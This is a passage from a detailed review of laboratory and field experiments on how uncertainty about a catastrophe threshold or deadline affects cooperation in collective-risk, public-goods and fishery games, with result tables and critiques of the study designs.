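| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 80–139 | 0 of 10 | 55% | 27% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 68–130 | 0 of 10 | 46% | 29% |
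| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 55–107 | 0 of 10 | 18% | 10% |

Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 lowered the average contribution by 36 chips, and widening it to 30 lowered the average by less than five more. When the range was 140 to 160, the group that gave the most contributed 139 chips. The risk starts to fall only at 140, so all ten groups faced certain catastrophe.

The groups with a range of 145 to 155 did better than the fourth column suggests. Four gave the 155 chips needed for complete safety, and the other six each had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The average chance across all ten groups was therefore at least 58%, compared with 80% for groups that knew the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg found no statistically significant difference between the two treatments, but with ten groups in each, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

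Difficulty coordinating would not explain the break, because it should have affected the narrower range more. To reach exactly 155 chips, some players have to give 15 and others 16, and the rules don't determine who gives the extra chip. Almost half of the players avoided this problem by proposing 160 chips, or 16 each, which is slightly more than the group needs. With a range of 140 to 160, giving 16 chips each is both fair and exactly enough for complete safety. In that range, 69% of players proposed a total of 160 and 64% pledged 16 chips, but only a third gave 16. Most players agreed on what the group should do but didn't do it, as one would expect in a prisoners' dilemma.

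In a group that contributed the average of 117 chips, a player who kept such a pledge by giving 16 finished more than €5 in debt, before counting the separate €20, while a player who gave nothing finished with almost €2. This may be why 30% of players in this treatment felt "very much" betrayed by others, compared with 10% when the threshold was known. With a range of 100 to 200, the share was only 16%, and Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that those players had not expected anything better.

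When players knew the threshold and the group's pledges fell short of 150, they gave more than they had promised. A narrow range of 145 to 155 was still on the favourable side of the dividing line, but it made cooperation more fragile, because some players responded to low pledges by giving more and others by giving less. With wider ranges, players broke their pledges whatever the total was.

The results also show a gradual decline in cooperation that the theory doesn't predict, and the large drop at the dividing line seems to be part of it. In theory, self-interested players should behave the same with a range of 20 chips as with a range of 100, but groups gave significantly more with the narrower range. As the range widened, the share of players who gave at least what they had pledged fell at every step. The share who gave either nothing or exactly ten chips rose from 38% with a range of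 20 chips to 44% with 30 and 66% with 100.

### What the design can establish

The 2014 experiment's strength is that it tested a precise prediction that could easily have failed. The formula uses only the prices of the chips and the size of the loss, so Barrett and Dannenberg had no free parameter to adjust after seeing the results. The two ranges on either side of the dividing line had the same average and required almost the same total for complete safety. Each student played in only one treatment, so no one could react to a change in the range. The most important comparison, between those two ranges, used only new groups.

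However, the experiment does not show exactly where behaviour changes. It includes one range just inside the line and one just outside, so the results would have been the same if behaviour changed at 12 chips or at 19. A stronger test would vary the loss or the price of a chip and check whether the point of change moves as the formula predicts.

Each treatment also had only ten groups. The players in a group see one another's pledges before they choose, so their decisions aren't independent and each group of ten counts as one observation. Ten groups per treatment are enough to detect a collapse in the success rate, but not to measure small effects, such as the possible harm from a range only ten chips wide. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, calculated from the 2012 results that seven groups per treatment would give an experiment an 80% chance of detecting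 a fall in the success rate from 80% to 10%.

All ten players had the same money, the same prices and the same potential loss, so 15 chips each was an obvious fair share when the threshold was 150. People who differed in what they could afford would first have to agree on who should pay more, and knowing the threshold wouldn't settle that.

Two further limits are that the players were students and that they knew the odds exactly. Nobody can say that every possible threshold at which an ice sheet melts is equally likely. Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, studied both issues with 1,500 people representative of the Spanish population in gender, age and education. Participants were in groups of five, and each had €5 in a safe that a thief might empty. A group could make the theft much less likely by putting enough money into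 a common pot. The amount needed was either €5 or €10. Some participants learned that the two amounts were equally likely, while others learned only that it would be one or the other.

Contributions were the same in both cases. With so many participants, the experiment would probably have revealed even a fairly small difference. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that many people form only a vague impression of a risk even when they know the exact odds, so withholding the odds changes little. The result makes it less likely that Barrett and Dannenberg's results depend on having told players the distribution, although the instructions didn't draw attention to the missing odds. Because nobody in the Spanish experiment played with a known threshold, it can't show whether uncertainty about the threshold reduces contributions in the general population. Risk-averse people in the Spanish experiment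 gave less and expected others to give less, whereas risk aversion made no difference in Magdeburg.

### Earlier experiments and replications

Barrett and Dannenberg compared their results with those of twelve earlier experiments, in which people either contributed to a public good or took from a shared resource. In most of them, groups of five played several rounds without communicating, and players usually learned nothing about the others' choices until the end. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that uncertainty made people less cooperative only when the range became much wider, and that moderate increases had no significant effect. In one experiment, however, uncertainty raised contributions when the average threshold was low, and in McBride's, it tended to lower them when the public good was worth little to the players, as the theory predicts. Four of the twelve studies are weak evidence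 because the experimenters gave participants false information about the game and their pay.

The closest replication, by Carlsson, Ek and Lange, did not find the collapse. Students in Vienna played a very similar game in groups of ten, also making proposals and pledges. When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, six in ten groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the groups' average chance of reaching it was 50%, compared with less than 1% in Magdeburg. When the range was 140 to 160, the average chance was 74%, compared with zero in Magdeburg. Neither result differed significantly from the known-threshold result.

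The immediate reason is that players in Vienna mostly kept their pledges, but why they did so is less clear. Players in Magdeburg had practice rounds, where they could learn that other people break their promises, and players in Vienna did not. Barrett and Dannenberg found no significant correlation between what people contributed in the practice rounds and what they gave in the real game. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because if practice had made everyone equally distrustful, there would be no correlation to find.

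An expensive chip also cost less in Vienna, €0.50 instead of €1.00, which moves the dividing line from 15.8 chips to 33.3. A range of 140 to 160 is then on the favourable side of the line, so the theory predicts the success of those groups, and their success does not contradict the result from Magdeburg. A range of 100 to 200 is still far outside, and there the theory failed in Vienna. The lower price may have helped, because each expensive chip returned its full cost to the group even if the catastrophe happened, compared with only half in Magdeburg.

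The two experiments support the claim that groups can cope with a narrow range of possible thresholds. They leave more doubt about whether a wide range always destroys cooperation or does so only when contributions are expensive and people have learned not to believe one another. Results from games with several rounds are also mixed. In their 2026 experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues found that uncertainty clearly reduced success when the average threshold was high, but did not significantly reduce contributions when it was low.

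A single decision also leaves out much of what happens in a negotiation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) points out that players in the one-shot game can judge one another only by their pledges, whereas countries can also see what others have done. Each group in Magdeburg also faced the same range throughout. In reality, scientists might narrow the range during negotiations, but by then a group that began with a wide range may already have stopped cooperating and have too little time left to recover.

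## Experiments with repeated decisions and early warnings

In the ten-round collective-risk game, players can see what the others have given and respond in later rounds. When Milinski and colleagues first ran it in 2008, players knew the €120 target but could not communicate, and ten groups played at each of three levels of risk. Five of the ten groups reached the target when missing it meant a 90% chance of losing everything. One of ten groups reached it when the risk was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

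Groups facing the lower risks had little reason to reach the target. At a 50% risk, players who all pay the fair share do no better on average than if nobody paid, and at 10% they do worse. At 90%, everyone would have gained from reaching the target, but half of the groups narrowly missed it despite knowing the threshold.

Groups in later experiments did better with the same target. All ten groups reached it in the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, as did nine out of ten in the one that Hurlstone and colleagues published in 2025. In both experiments, players could communicate, and groups that missed the target were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money, the same loss on average as in the earlier work.

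Communication is the more likely reason for the improvement. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which software made three players give the maximum for three rounds and the other three give nothing. The players then chose for themselves, and those who had kept their money still gave much less than the others. When players could announce how much they planned to give by the end, the richer ones promised to make up the difference, the poorer ones believed them, and far more groups avoided the loss.

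### Known odds and unknown odds

Dannenberg and colleagues compared a known threshold of €120 with an uncertain one between €0 and €240. Some groups facing the uncertain threshold knew the odds, and others did not. The players were 180 students in Magdeburg, in ten groups per treatment.

| | Threshold known | Odds known | Odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first proposal for the group | €121.80 | €124.10 | €122.90 |
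| Average group contribution | €121.20 | €101.40 | €83.00 |
| Lowest and highest group contribution | €120–126 | €58–122 | €26–118 |
| Groups that gave at least €100 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Groups that gave at least €120 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Players who gave less than planned because others gave little | 3% | 25% | 40% |

Players proposed almost the same total in every treatment, but they followed through only when they knew the threshold. When they knew it, contributions rose over the ten rounds. In the other two treatments, contributions fell, as they usually do in public goods games without a threshold.

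Under uncertainty, groups could cooperate well and still miss the threshold, which helps explain their low success rates. When the threshold could be anywhere from €0 to €240, a group could be certain of reaching it only by giving away everything, which left nothing to protect. Groups that knew the odds gave, on average, almost exactly the €100 that is best for the group. Giving less reduces the expected payoff only slightly. If the players contribute equally, each can expect €12.03 when the group gives €100 and €11.31 when it gives €60. Even a group that gave €100 was more likely than not to suffer the loss.

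The players' high contributions need explaining. If they had made a single decision and cared only about their own average earnings, the group's total in equilibrium would have been €0, €20 or €40. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* suggests one possible explanation, which is that the €20 gaps between possible thresholds give players a reason to keep paying so that the group reaches the next one.

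The 2025 experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues casts doubt on this explanation. Their threshold could be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 240, so there were no steps to aim for. If everyone has given $2 in each of the first nine rounds, and the other five players do so again in the tenth, a player who gives another $2 can expect $11.00, while one who gives nothing can expect $11.94. With the €20 steps, giving was the better choice. Yet groups in this experiment contributed $101.40 on average, the same figure as in Magdeburg.

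The evidence that ambiguity does additional harm is weaker than the averages suggest. Dannenberg and colleagues describe its effect as particularly severe, but groups varied so much that the €18 gap between those that knew the odds and those that didn't could be due to chance. It was not statistically significant in their regressions, which control for first proposals and first-round contributions. Withholding the odds also made no difference in the much larger Spanish experiment. Ambiguity may instead make outcomes less predictable. Contributions varied more between groups when the odds were unknown, although this evidence is also only suggestive.

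### What the first round predicts

In the first round, players gave nearly as much when they didn't know the threshold as when they did. The average group gave €11.80 with a known threshold, €11.60 with an unknown threshold but known odds, and €10.60 with unknown odds. Play in later rounds depended on whether they knew the threshold.

When players knew the threshold, groups that started slowly gave more later and caught up. The correlation between first-round and later contributions was −0.84. Under uncertainty it was positive, at 0.72 with known odds and 0.78 with unknown odds, so groups that gave little at first usually gave little later. The group that gave only €26 in total had started with €6, and the most generous group facing unknown odds had started with €14. Players who know the threshold can work out how far behind they are, while those who don't can only go by one another's behaviour.

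Proposals predicted later contributions much less well than early contributions did. The correlation between proposals and later contributions was 0.58 when players knew the odds and 0.24, not significantly different from zero, when they did not. Across the two uncertain treatments, each extra euro contributed in the first round was associated with about €5.65 more over the other nine rounds. Dannenberg and colleagues argue that an early contribution is a credible signal because, unlike a proposal, it costs money.

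Public goods experiments without a threshold show a similar pattern. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports on games in 134 Honduran villages. Each additional lempira, the local currency, in average contributions over the first three rounds multiplied the odds of ending on the high-cooperation path by about 1.85.

Neither result proves that generous starts cause success. A group with generous members will give more in the first round and in later ones, even if nobody responds to what others give. The Magdeburg questionnaire is some evidence that players did respond, since 40% of those facing unknown odds said they had cut their contributions because others gave little. An experimenter could test whether early generosity causes success by having software make the first contributions, high in some groups and low in others, under an uncertain threshold.

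### A warning halfway through the game

An early warning is new information that narrows the range in which the threshold may lie. In 2025, Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning halfway through a game can still rescue cooperation. The experiment involved 240 people at the University of Western Australia, with ten groups of six in each treatment.

Three treatments began with a threshold between $0 and $240. Before round 6, some groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, which cut the range by 70%. Others learned that it lay between $108 and $132, a cut of 90%. The remaining groups received no warning. All groups then made new proposals and pledges.

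| | Known to be $120 | $0–240 throughout | Narrowed to $84–156 | Narrowed to $108–132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average group contribution | $119.00 | $101.40 | $109.40 | $124.20 |
| Groups that gave at least $120 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average chance of avoiding the loss | 90% | 42% | 38% | 61% |
| Groups certain to avoid the loss | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The more precise warning raised contributions to the level of groups that had known the threshold from the start. Contributions jumped in round 6 and then declined slowly. In the second half of the game, groups that received this warning gave significantly more than groups without a warning. The less precise warning stopped contributions from declining but did not raise them significantly.

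The effect on safety is less certain. The precise warning raised the average chance of avoiding the loss from 42% to 61%, but this difference was not statistically significant with ten groups in each treatment. Hurlstone and colleagues think a larger experiment would have confirmed the effect.

Groups given the less precise warning contributed more on average than groups given no warning, but had a slightly lower chance of avoiding the loss. The warning ruled out the lowest thresholds as well as the highest. A group that gives $101 has a 42% chance of success if the threshold may lie anywhere from $0 to $240, but only a 24% chance if it lies between $84 and $156. Comparing how many groups reached $120 avoids this problem, and by that measure the less precise warning made almost no difference.

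Few groups made themselves completely safe even after the precise warning, although doing so would have taken only $22 per player instead of $20. If all six players give $20, each can expect to keep $11.00. If all six give $22, each keeps $18.00 for certain. But a player who gives only $20 when the other five give $22 can expect to keep $18.50, so each player still has a small incentive to free ride.

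### A warning that the threshold is closer

Scientists may also discover that a threshold is closer than they had thought, so avoiding it takes more effort. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 750 online participants. Each of the six treatments had 25 groups of five, and every player started with 40 tokens. The table shows how many groups gave at least 100 tokens, half of their total, and how many gave at least 150.

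| Possible thresholds | Gave at least 100 | Gave at least 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 of 25 | not compared |
| 50 to 150 | 20 of 25 | not compared |
| 150 | nearly all | 16 of 25 |
| 100 to 200 | nearly all | 7 of 25 |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 24 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 25 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

(The paper gives 90% for the 24 groups in the fifth row, which is impossible with 25 groups. Its significance test matches 24.)

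Uncertainty significantly reduced contributions only at the high threshold, where it also cut the success rate from 64% to 28%. At the low threshold, the success rate fell from 100% to 80%, a drop at the edge of statistical significance.

Only 64% of the groups succeeded, although they all knew exactly what to do. A higher threshold makes cooperation less rewarding and riskier. With a threshold of 100, each player keeps 20 tokens if everyone gives the fair share, compared with 4 if nobody gives anything. With a threshold of 150, each player keeps only 10 if the group succeeds. A player who gives the fair share of 30 ends up with 1 token if the others don't give enough, so giving is worthwhile only if there is at least a one in three chance that the others do their part. With the lower threshold, a one in nine chance is enough.

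Both warnings led groups to contribute much more in the second half, and proposals and pledges also rose. The warned groups' total contributions caught up with those of groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start, but they were not significantly more likely than those groups to reach 150 tokens.

Lack of time was part of the problem, because five players can give at most 100 tokens in five rounds. A group on course for 100 tokens has 50 at the halfway point, and can then reach 150 only if everyone gives the maximum in every remaining round. A group that has 60 tokens at that point can still reach 150 if a few contributions are below the maximum, but it cannot reach 165, the top of the wider of the two new ranges.

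Time does not explain everything, because groups facing the range of 100 to 200 had all ten rounds and did no better. The fairest test of lateness compares groups that received the precise warning with groups that knew from the beginning that the threshold was 150, since both knew almost exactly what they needed. Of the warned groups, 36% reached 150 tokens, compared with 64% of the others. The gap is large, but with 25 groups in each treatment it could still be due to chance.

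### The cooperative and Nash predictions

Hurlstone and colleagues explain both sets of results by comparing contributions with two predictions. The cooperative prediction is the total that gives the group the highest average earnings. The Nash prediction is the total at which no player gains by giving a little more or less. The researchers model the ten rounds as a single decision and assume that players are identical and risk-neutral.

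In this model, a player expects to end up with

(*X* − *q*) × (0.1 + 0.9 × *F*)

where *X* is the player's starting money, *q* is what the player gives over the whole game, and *F* is the probability that the group reaches the threshold. One more dollar within the range of possible thresholds raises *F* by 1 divided by the width of the range. It costs less than a dollar on average, because the player might have lost 90% of that dollar anyway.

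The figures for the 2025 experiment show why only the precise warning made a difference. If each of the six players has given $20 and has $20 left, the total is $120 and the group has a 50% chance of success. Giving one more dollar then costs the giver $0.55 on average.

| Possible thresholds | Average gain to the giver | Average gain to the group |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $240 | $0.08 | $0.45 |
| $84 to $156 | $0.25 | $1.50 |
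| $108 to $132 | $0.75 | $4.50 |

With the widest range, giving the extra dollar isn't worthwhile for either the group or the giver. After the less precise warning, it is worthwhile for the group but not for the giver, and after the precise warning, it is worthwhile for both.

The next table gives the resulting predictions for both experiments, in dollars for 2025 and tokens for 2026. The last column shows which prediction the contributions matched, according to Hurlstone and colleagues.

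| Possible thresholds | Cooperative prediction | Nash prediction | Contributions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: 120 | 120 | 120 | both |
| 2025: 0 to 240 | 107 | 11 | cooperative |
| 2025: narrowed to 84–156 | 156 | 99 | cooperative, for the old range |
| 2025: narrowed to 108–132 | 132 | 125 | Nash |
| 2026: 100 | 100 | 100 | both |
| 2026: 50 to 150 | 119 | 66 | cooperative |
| 2026: 150 | 150 | 150 | both |
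| 2026: 100 to 200 | 144 | 107 | cooperative |
| 2026: narrowed to 135–165 | 165 | 143 | Nash |
| 2026: narrowed to 145–155 | 155 | 153 | Nash |

On this account, groups that face uncertainty from the start coordinate on what is best for the group. This explains why uncertainty lowered contributions in 2025 but not at the low threshold in 2026. With a range of $0 to $240, the best total for the group is below the known threshold of $120, but with a range of 50 to 150 tokens it is above the known threshold of 100. A sufficiently precise warning then moves groups to the Nash prediction for the new range. In 2026 this prediction was 143 tokens after the less precise warning, too few to reach 150. After the precise warning it was 153, so the model predicted success, but most groups fell short.

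The account fits the averages well, but it uses the cooperative prediction for groups without a warning and the Nash prediction for groups that have had one. The model doesn't explain why a warning should make players more self-interested. It is also not always possible to distinguish the two predictions using the data. After the less precise warning in 2025, groups gave $109.40 on average, which is statistically compatible with both the cooperative prediction for the old range ($107) and the Nash prediction for the new one ($99). The warning may therefore have changed what players were aiming for without changing how much they gave.

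A simpler possibility is that people aim for the middle of the range and fall short of it when the incentive to give is weak. In the Magdeburg experiment, players proposed about €120 whether or not they knew the threshold. In the 2025 experiment, groups proposed about $120 after the precise warning, although they needed $132 to be safe. In the 2026 experiment, first proposals were close to 100 tokens whenever the average threshold was 100. Experiments with asymmetrical ranges, or with some thresholds likelier than others, would separate the two explanations, because the best total for the group would then move away from the middle.

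### What repetition changes

Uncertainty seems to reduce cooperation less when people decide repeatedly. In the one-shot game, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation broke down once the range of possible thresholds was wider than the dividing line, and groups facing a threshold between 100 and 200 chips had almost no chance of avoiding the catastrophe. In the repeated games with a range of 0 to 240, the average chance of avoiding it was about 42%.

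Those percentages exaggerate the difference, because a range that starts at zero includes thresholds that almost any group would reach. The high-threshold groups in the 2026 experiment allow a closer comparison, because they also faced a range of 100 to 200 and could give at most 200 units in total. The most generous group in the one-shot game gave only 107 chips, while nearly all groups in the repeated game gave at least 100 tokens, and 7 of 25 reached 150.

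The one-shot and repeated games also differed in their incentives. The Nash prediction was zero in the one-shot game and 107 tokens in the repeated one, so self-interest favoured higher contributions in the repeated game. Groups in the Vienna replication had a 50% chance of success with a single decision. Nobody has yet had some groups play a game once and others play it over ten rounds, with the same prices and losses.

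In the experiments, players who knew the threshold used the extra rounds to make up for a slow start. When players didn't know it, they tended to lower their contributions as others lowered theirs. The extra rounds also let players revise their pledges. In the 2026 experiment, proposals and pledges from round 1 were poor predictors of a group's total contributions, while those from round 6 were good ones. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that countries should submit new commitments after a warning. However, the later pledges were easier to match to the total, because they covered all ten rounds and players had already made half of their contributions.

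### How precise a warning must be

Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that a warning may need to reduce uncertainty to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value. Those percentages mean different things in different experiments. The successful warning in 2025 placed the threshold within 10% of $120. The range of 145 to 155, which worked in the one-shot game and which groups received as a precise warning in 2026, is within about 3% of 150. Both ranges are a tenth as wide as the widest range in their respective experiments, but a negotiator can learn little from that about how accurate a forecast has to be.

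In the model, a better measure is how much players have to lose. Self-interested players will make the group completely safe only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the dividing line, which here is the loss each would suffer divided by the cost of one more unit. With an average threshold of $120, as in the 2025 experiment, the dividing line is about $17. The precise warning left a range of $24, so the model predicts that groups would stop at about $125, and they gave $124.20.

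Higher thresholds therefore require more precise information. In the 2026 experiment, for self-interest to support complete safety, the range could be no wider than about 17 tokens when the average threshold is 100 and about 8 when it is 150, because players who have given three quarters of their money have less left to protect. The precise warning, with a range of 10 tokens, was slightly too wide for an average threshold of 150. When the range is too wide, self-interest still supports smaller contributions, which give the group some chance of success, whereas in the one-shot game it suddenly stops supporting contributions.

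The players in these experiments knew that the new range was correct, but outside the laboratory a warning may be wrong or go unnoticed. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) discusses the limitations of the statistical signals that scientists use to judge whether a climate tipping point is near, and alternative explanations for those signals. Uncertainty also tends to shrink only as the threshold approaches, when less time remains to act. In both experiments the warning came exactly halfway through, and nobody has tested how an earlier, less precise warning compares with a later, more precise one. The players also did not know that a warning might come. Negotiators who expect better information might prepare for it or put off costly decisions until it arrives.

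## Human experiments in which uncertainty did less harm

In several experiments, people facing an uncertain catastrophe cooperated at least as much as a comparison group. Few of these results contradict the collapse in cooperation that Barrett and Dannenberg found in Magdeburg. Some experiments compared an uncertain threshold with no threshold, whereas the Magdeburg experiments compared it with a known one. In others, the players knew how much effort would keep them safe but were unsure about something else.

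### Gradual and dangerous climate change

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, asked whether an uncertain threshold is better than none. Another 100 students in Magdeburg played the one-shot poker-chip game without a possible catastrophe. This version represents "gradual" climate change, in which every cut in emissions does a little good. The table compares it with the 2012 treatment in which the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips. In both versions, self-interested players should contribute nothing.

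| | No catastrophe possible | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Total that is best for the group | 100 | 200 |
| Average proposal for the group | 116 | 166 |
| Average group contribution | 49 | 77 |
| Lowest and highest group contribution | 22–75 | 55–107 |
| Players who gave nothing | 42% | 30% |
| Players who gave at least what they pledged | 33% | 18% |

The prospect of a catastrophe raised contributions by more than half, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A quarter of the players who faced a catastrophe bought expensive chips, and no other players did. But 77 chips were still too few to reduce the risk. As a share of the total that was best for the group, contributions fell from about half to 39%.

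Uncertainty itself probably didn't cause the increase, because the catastrophe also made cooperation pay better. Each player finished €4 better off if everyone cooperated than if nobody did when there was no threshold, and €14 better off when the threshold was uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that people in ordinary public goods games reliably give more when cooperation pays better. An uncertain threshold may therefore encourage more effort than no threshold, though far less than a known one.

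### Taking from a shared stock

Many experiments on shared resources reverse the task. Players take from a common stock, such as fish, and cooperate by leaving some behind. Schill, Lindahl and Crépin (2015), in *Collective action and the risk of ecosystem regime shifts*, ran such a game in a laboratory, where the stock might suddenly begin to regrow more slowly. When this change was certain or very likely, groups more often reached an early agreement about how much to take, and groups that did so were more likely to avoid the change. *Avoiding catastrophic collapse in small-scale fisheries through inefficient cooperation* (2023) reports that fishers also formed agreements more often when such a change was possible. Most groups with agreements took less than the efficient amount, which kept them from triggering the change.

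In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (2020), Rocha, Schill and colleagues ran a similar game with 256 fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. The fishers sat in groups of four, could talk freely and chose their catches in private. Each fish earned them 500 pesos, about $0.14. The stock started at 50 fish and regrew by up to ten per round.

After six rounds, the researchers refilled the stock and told most groups about a climate event. After the event, any stock of 5 to 27 fish would regrow by only one fish per round. The event was certain for some groups. For others, it had a 50% chance of happening each round, or a chance somewhere between 10% and 90%. The remaining groups continued without a threshold.

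In Schill and Rocha (2019), *Uncertainty can help protect local commons in the face of climate change*, the median stock left after fishing was 27 fish without a threshold, 29 with a certain one, and 31 in both uncertain treatments. Five of the 16 groups without a threshold used up their stock, but none of the 16 with unknown odds did. After adjusting for community and for play in the first six rounds, groups with unknown odds kept about five more fish than groups facing a certain threshold. In the working-paper version, *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2019) estimate that each player also caught half a fish less per round when the chance was 50%, and about a fifth of a fish less in the other two threshold treatments.

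These fishers knew exactly where the threshold would be if it appeared. A group that always left 28 fish was safe whether or not it did. A stock of 28 regrows by ten fish per round, the maximum for any stock without a threshold. Without the threshold, a group could fish the stock down to 20 and still get the same regrowth, so staying safe meant giving up only eight fish once, or two per player.

Players also had a selfish reason to hold back. Suppose a group leaves 28 fish each round and one player takes an extra one. If the event has happened, only one fish grows back and the group must go a round without fishing to recover. The player has gained one fish but lost their quarter of a ten-fish catch. Even with a 50% chance that the event has happened, the average loss is about 1.4 fish, provided the game continues. The uncertainty also shrank quickly, because an event with a 50% chance in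 every round has an 88% chance of happening within three rounds.

The higher stocks are weak evidence of greater cooperation, since groups without a threshold had no reason to leave as many fish. The groups that used up their stock are better evidence, but there were only five. About half of the groups facing a possible threshold still let the stock fall below 28 at some point, whatever they knew about the odds. The share ranged from a quarter in one community to about 90% in another, where the community affected the stock more than uncertainty did.

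Schill and Rocha suggest that uncertainty helped players keep trusting one another. Players saw only the size of the stock, so when it was unexpectedly low they could blame the climate instead of each other. In the ten-round game in Magdeburg, everyone could see who had given little. The explanation is plausible, but Schill and Rocha's experiment did not vary what players could see. Fishing experience is a less likely explanation, because Schill and colleagues had already found that risk helped cooperation in the laboratory.

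The good results are not explained by players taking instead of giving, either. In *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty*, Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter (2022) had 318 students in Delaware claim tokens from a shared pot in groups of six. If a group's total claims exceeded the threshold, everyone in the group earned nothing for that round. The threshold was either known to be 100 or equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150, and some players facing the uncertain threshold did not know the odds. In some rounds, players could chat for 90 seconds before deciding.

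| | Threshold known | Odds known | Odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim per player, without chat | 16.5 | 19.5 | 18.2 |
| Average claim per player, with chat | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Share of decisions followed by collapse, without chat | 23% | 62% | 55% |
| Share of decisions followed by collapse, with chat | 5% | 45% | 36% |
| Earnings as a share of the best possible average, without chat | 74% | 60% | 70% |
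| Earnings as a share of the best possible average, with chat | 92% | 80% | 80% |

Uncertainty led players to claim more and made collapse much more common, but part of the damage was unavoidable. Claiming a total of 100 tokens maximizes a group's average earnings in all three treatments, but it leads to collapse in one round out of three if the threshold may be 50. With chat, groups that didn't know the odds collapsed only slightly more often than that. The last two rows of the table therefore compare earnings with the most a group could expect, which is 16.7 tokens per player with a known threshold and 11.1 with an uncertain one.

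The incentives in this game resemble those in Magdeburg. If the other five players together claim 83 tokens, a player who claims the remaining 17 earns 11 on average. A player who instead claims 67, betting that the threshold is at least 150, earns 22 on average. Complete safety also requires a large sacrifice, because the group would have to limit itself to 50 tokens. Chat still reduced overuse. Because the same game was played with and without chat, this is good evidence that talking helps.

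### How much the good is worth

McBride tested the prediction that uncertainty raises contributions to a valuable good and lowers contributions to a less valuable one. Students in Los Angeles played without communicating, in groups of five that changed every round. Each had one token to keep or spend. If enough players spent theirs, everyone in the group received a good worth three or six tokens. The table shows the predicted number of contributors, followed by the actual average from round 8 onwards.

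| Value of the good | Threshold known to be 3 | Equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4 | Equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 3 predicted, 2.67 observed | not tested | 0 predicted, 2.30 observed |
| 6 tokens | 3 predicted, 3.43 observed | 4 predicted, 3.45 observed | 5 predicted, 3.56 observed |

The averages moved in the predicted directions, but only slightly. The fall at the lower value comes from a single session and could be due to chance. The rise at the higher value is also uncertain, because McBride treated every decision as independent in the tests, although each student made about 30. The range changed halfway through seven sessions, and contributions moved as predicted in four of them.

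McBride also asked players how many others they expected to contribute, and used the answers to calculate each player's chance of deciding whether the group succeeded. As this chance rose, the share of players who contributed rose from below one half to about three quarters. But only 65% of decisions would have maximized the player's average earnings. Players responded to the incentives in the theory, but much less sharply than the theory predicts.

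This weak response did little damage because the possible thresholds started at one contributor. With the less valuable good and the widest range, 2.3 contributors gave a group a 46% chance of success, although the theory predicts that nobody will contribute. In the one-shot game with poker chips, where the range began at 100, similarly weak contributions gave almost no protection. *Voluntary contributions with risky and uncertain marginal returns* (Levati and Morone, 2009) found that in public goods games without a threshold, too, the effect of uncertain returns on contributions depends on the values the experimenter chooses.

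### An unknown deadline

In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) kept the target certain and made the deadline uncertain. Students in Brussels played the collective-risk game without communicating, with the usual target of 120 units and a 90% risk. Twelve groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. For 14 groups, it could end after round 8 or any later round, with a probability of one third each time. For another 15, it could end after round 6 or any later round, with a probability of one fifth each time. The average length was ten rounds in all three treatments.

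A group that gives the usual 12 units per round reaches the target only in round 10. The game had a 56% chance of ending before then in the second treatment and a 59% chance in the third. Players could remove this risk without giving more in total if they each gave the required 20 units by round 8 or round 6, but they then had less time to find out whether the others would give too.

Players gave earlier when the deadline was uncertain, and more so when the uncertainty was greater. This fits earlier models in which a known deadline encourages people to wait. But giving earlier didn't raise the success rate. About two thirds of groups succeeded when they knew the deadline, and a similar share succeeded under moderate uncertainty, but fewer did when the game could end after round 6. In the groups that succeeded, uncertainty also made contributions less equal, with more players giving either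 more or less than the fair share.

When the deadline was uncertain, members of successful groups tended to give more after the others had given more, and less after the others had given less. Members of unsuccessful groups did this less or not at all. Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that reciprocity helped groups coordinate. Their simulations support this conclusion. A strategy of giving as long as others gave became more common when the deadline was uncertain, while always giving 2 units was stable only when the deadline was known.

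The comparison between successful and unsuccessful groups is weaker evidence because members of a group that has reached 120 units can all stop giving at about the same time, which would look like reciprocity if the analysis included those rounds. Reciprocity can also hurt, as it seems to have done in the ten-round game in Magdeburg when groups facing an uncertain threshold started slowly.

### Shocks that nobody announced

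Real groups may not even know what kinds of trouble to expect. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Port of Mars, an online game about a settlement on Mars. The settlement's health starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round. Each of the five players normally has ten blocks of time per round, and can use each block either to raise health by one or to work towards personal goals. If health reaches zero, everyone loses; otherwise, the player with the most points wins.

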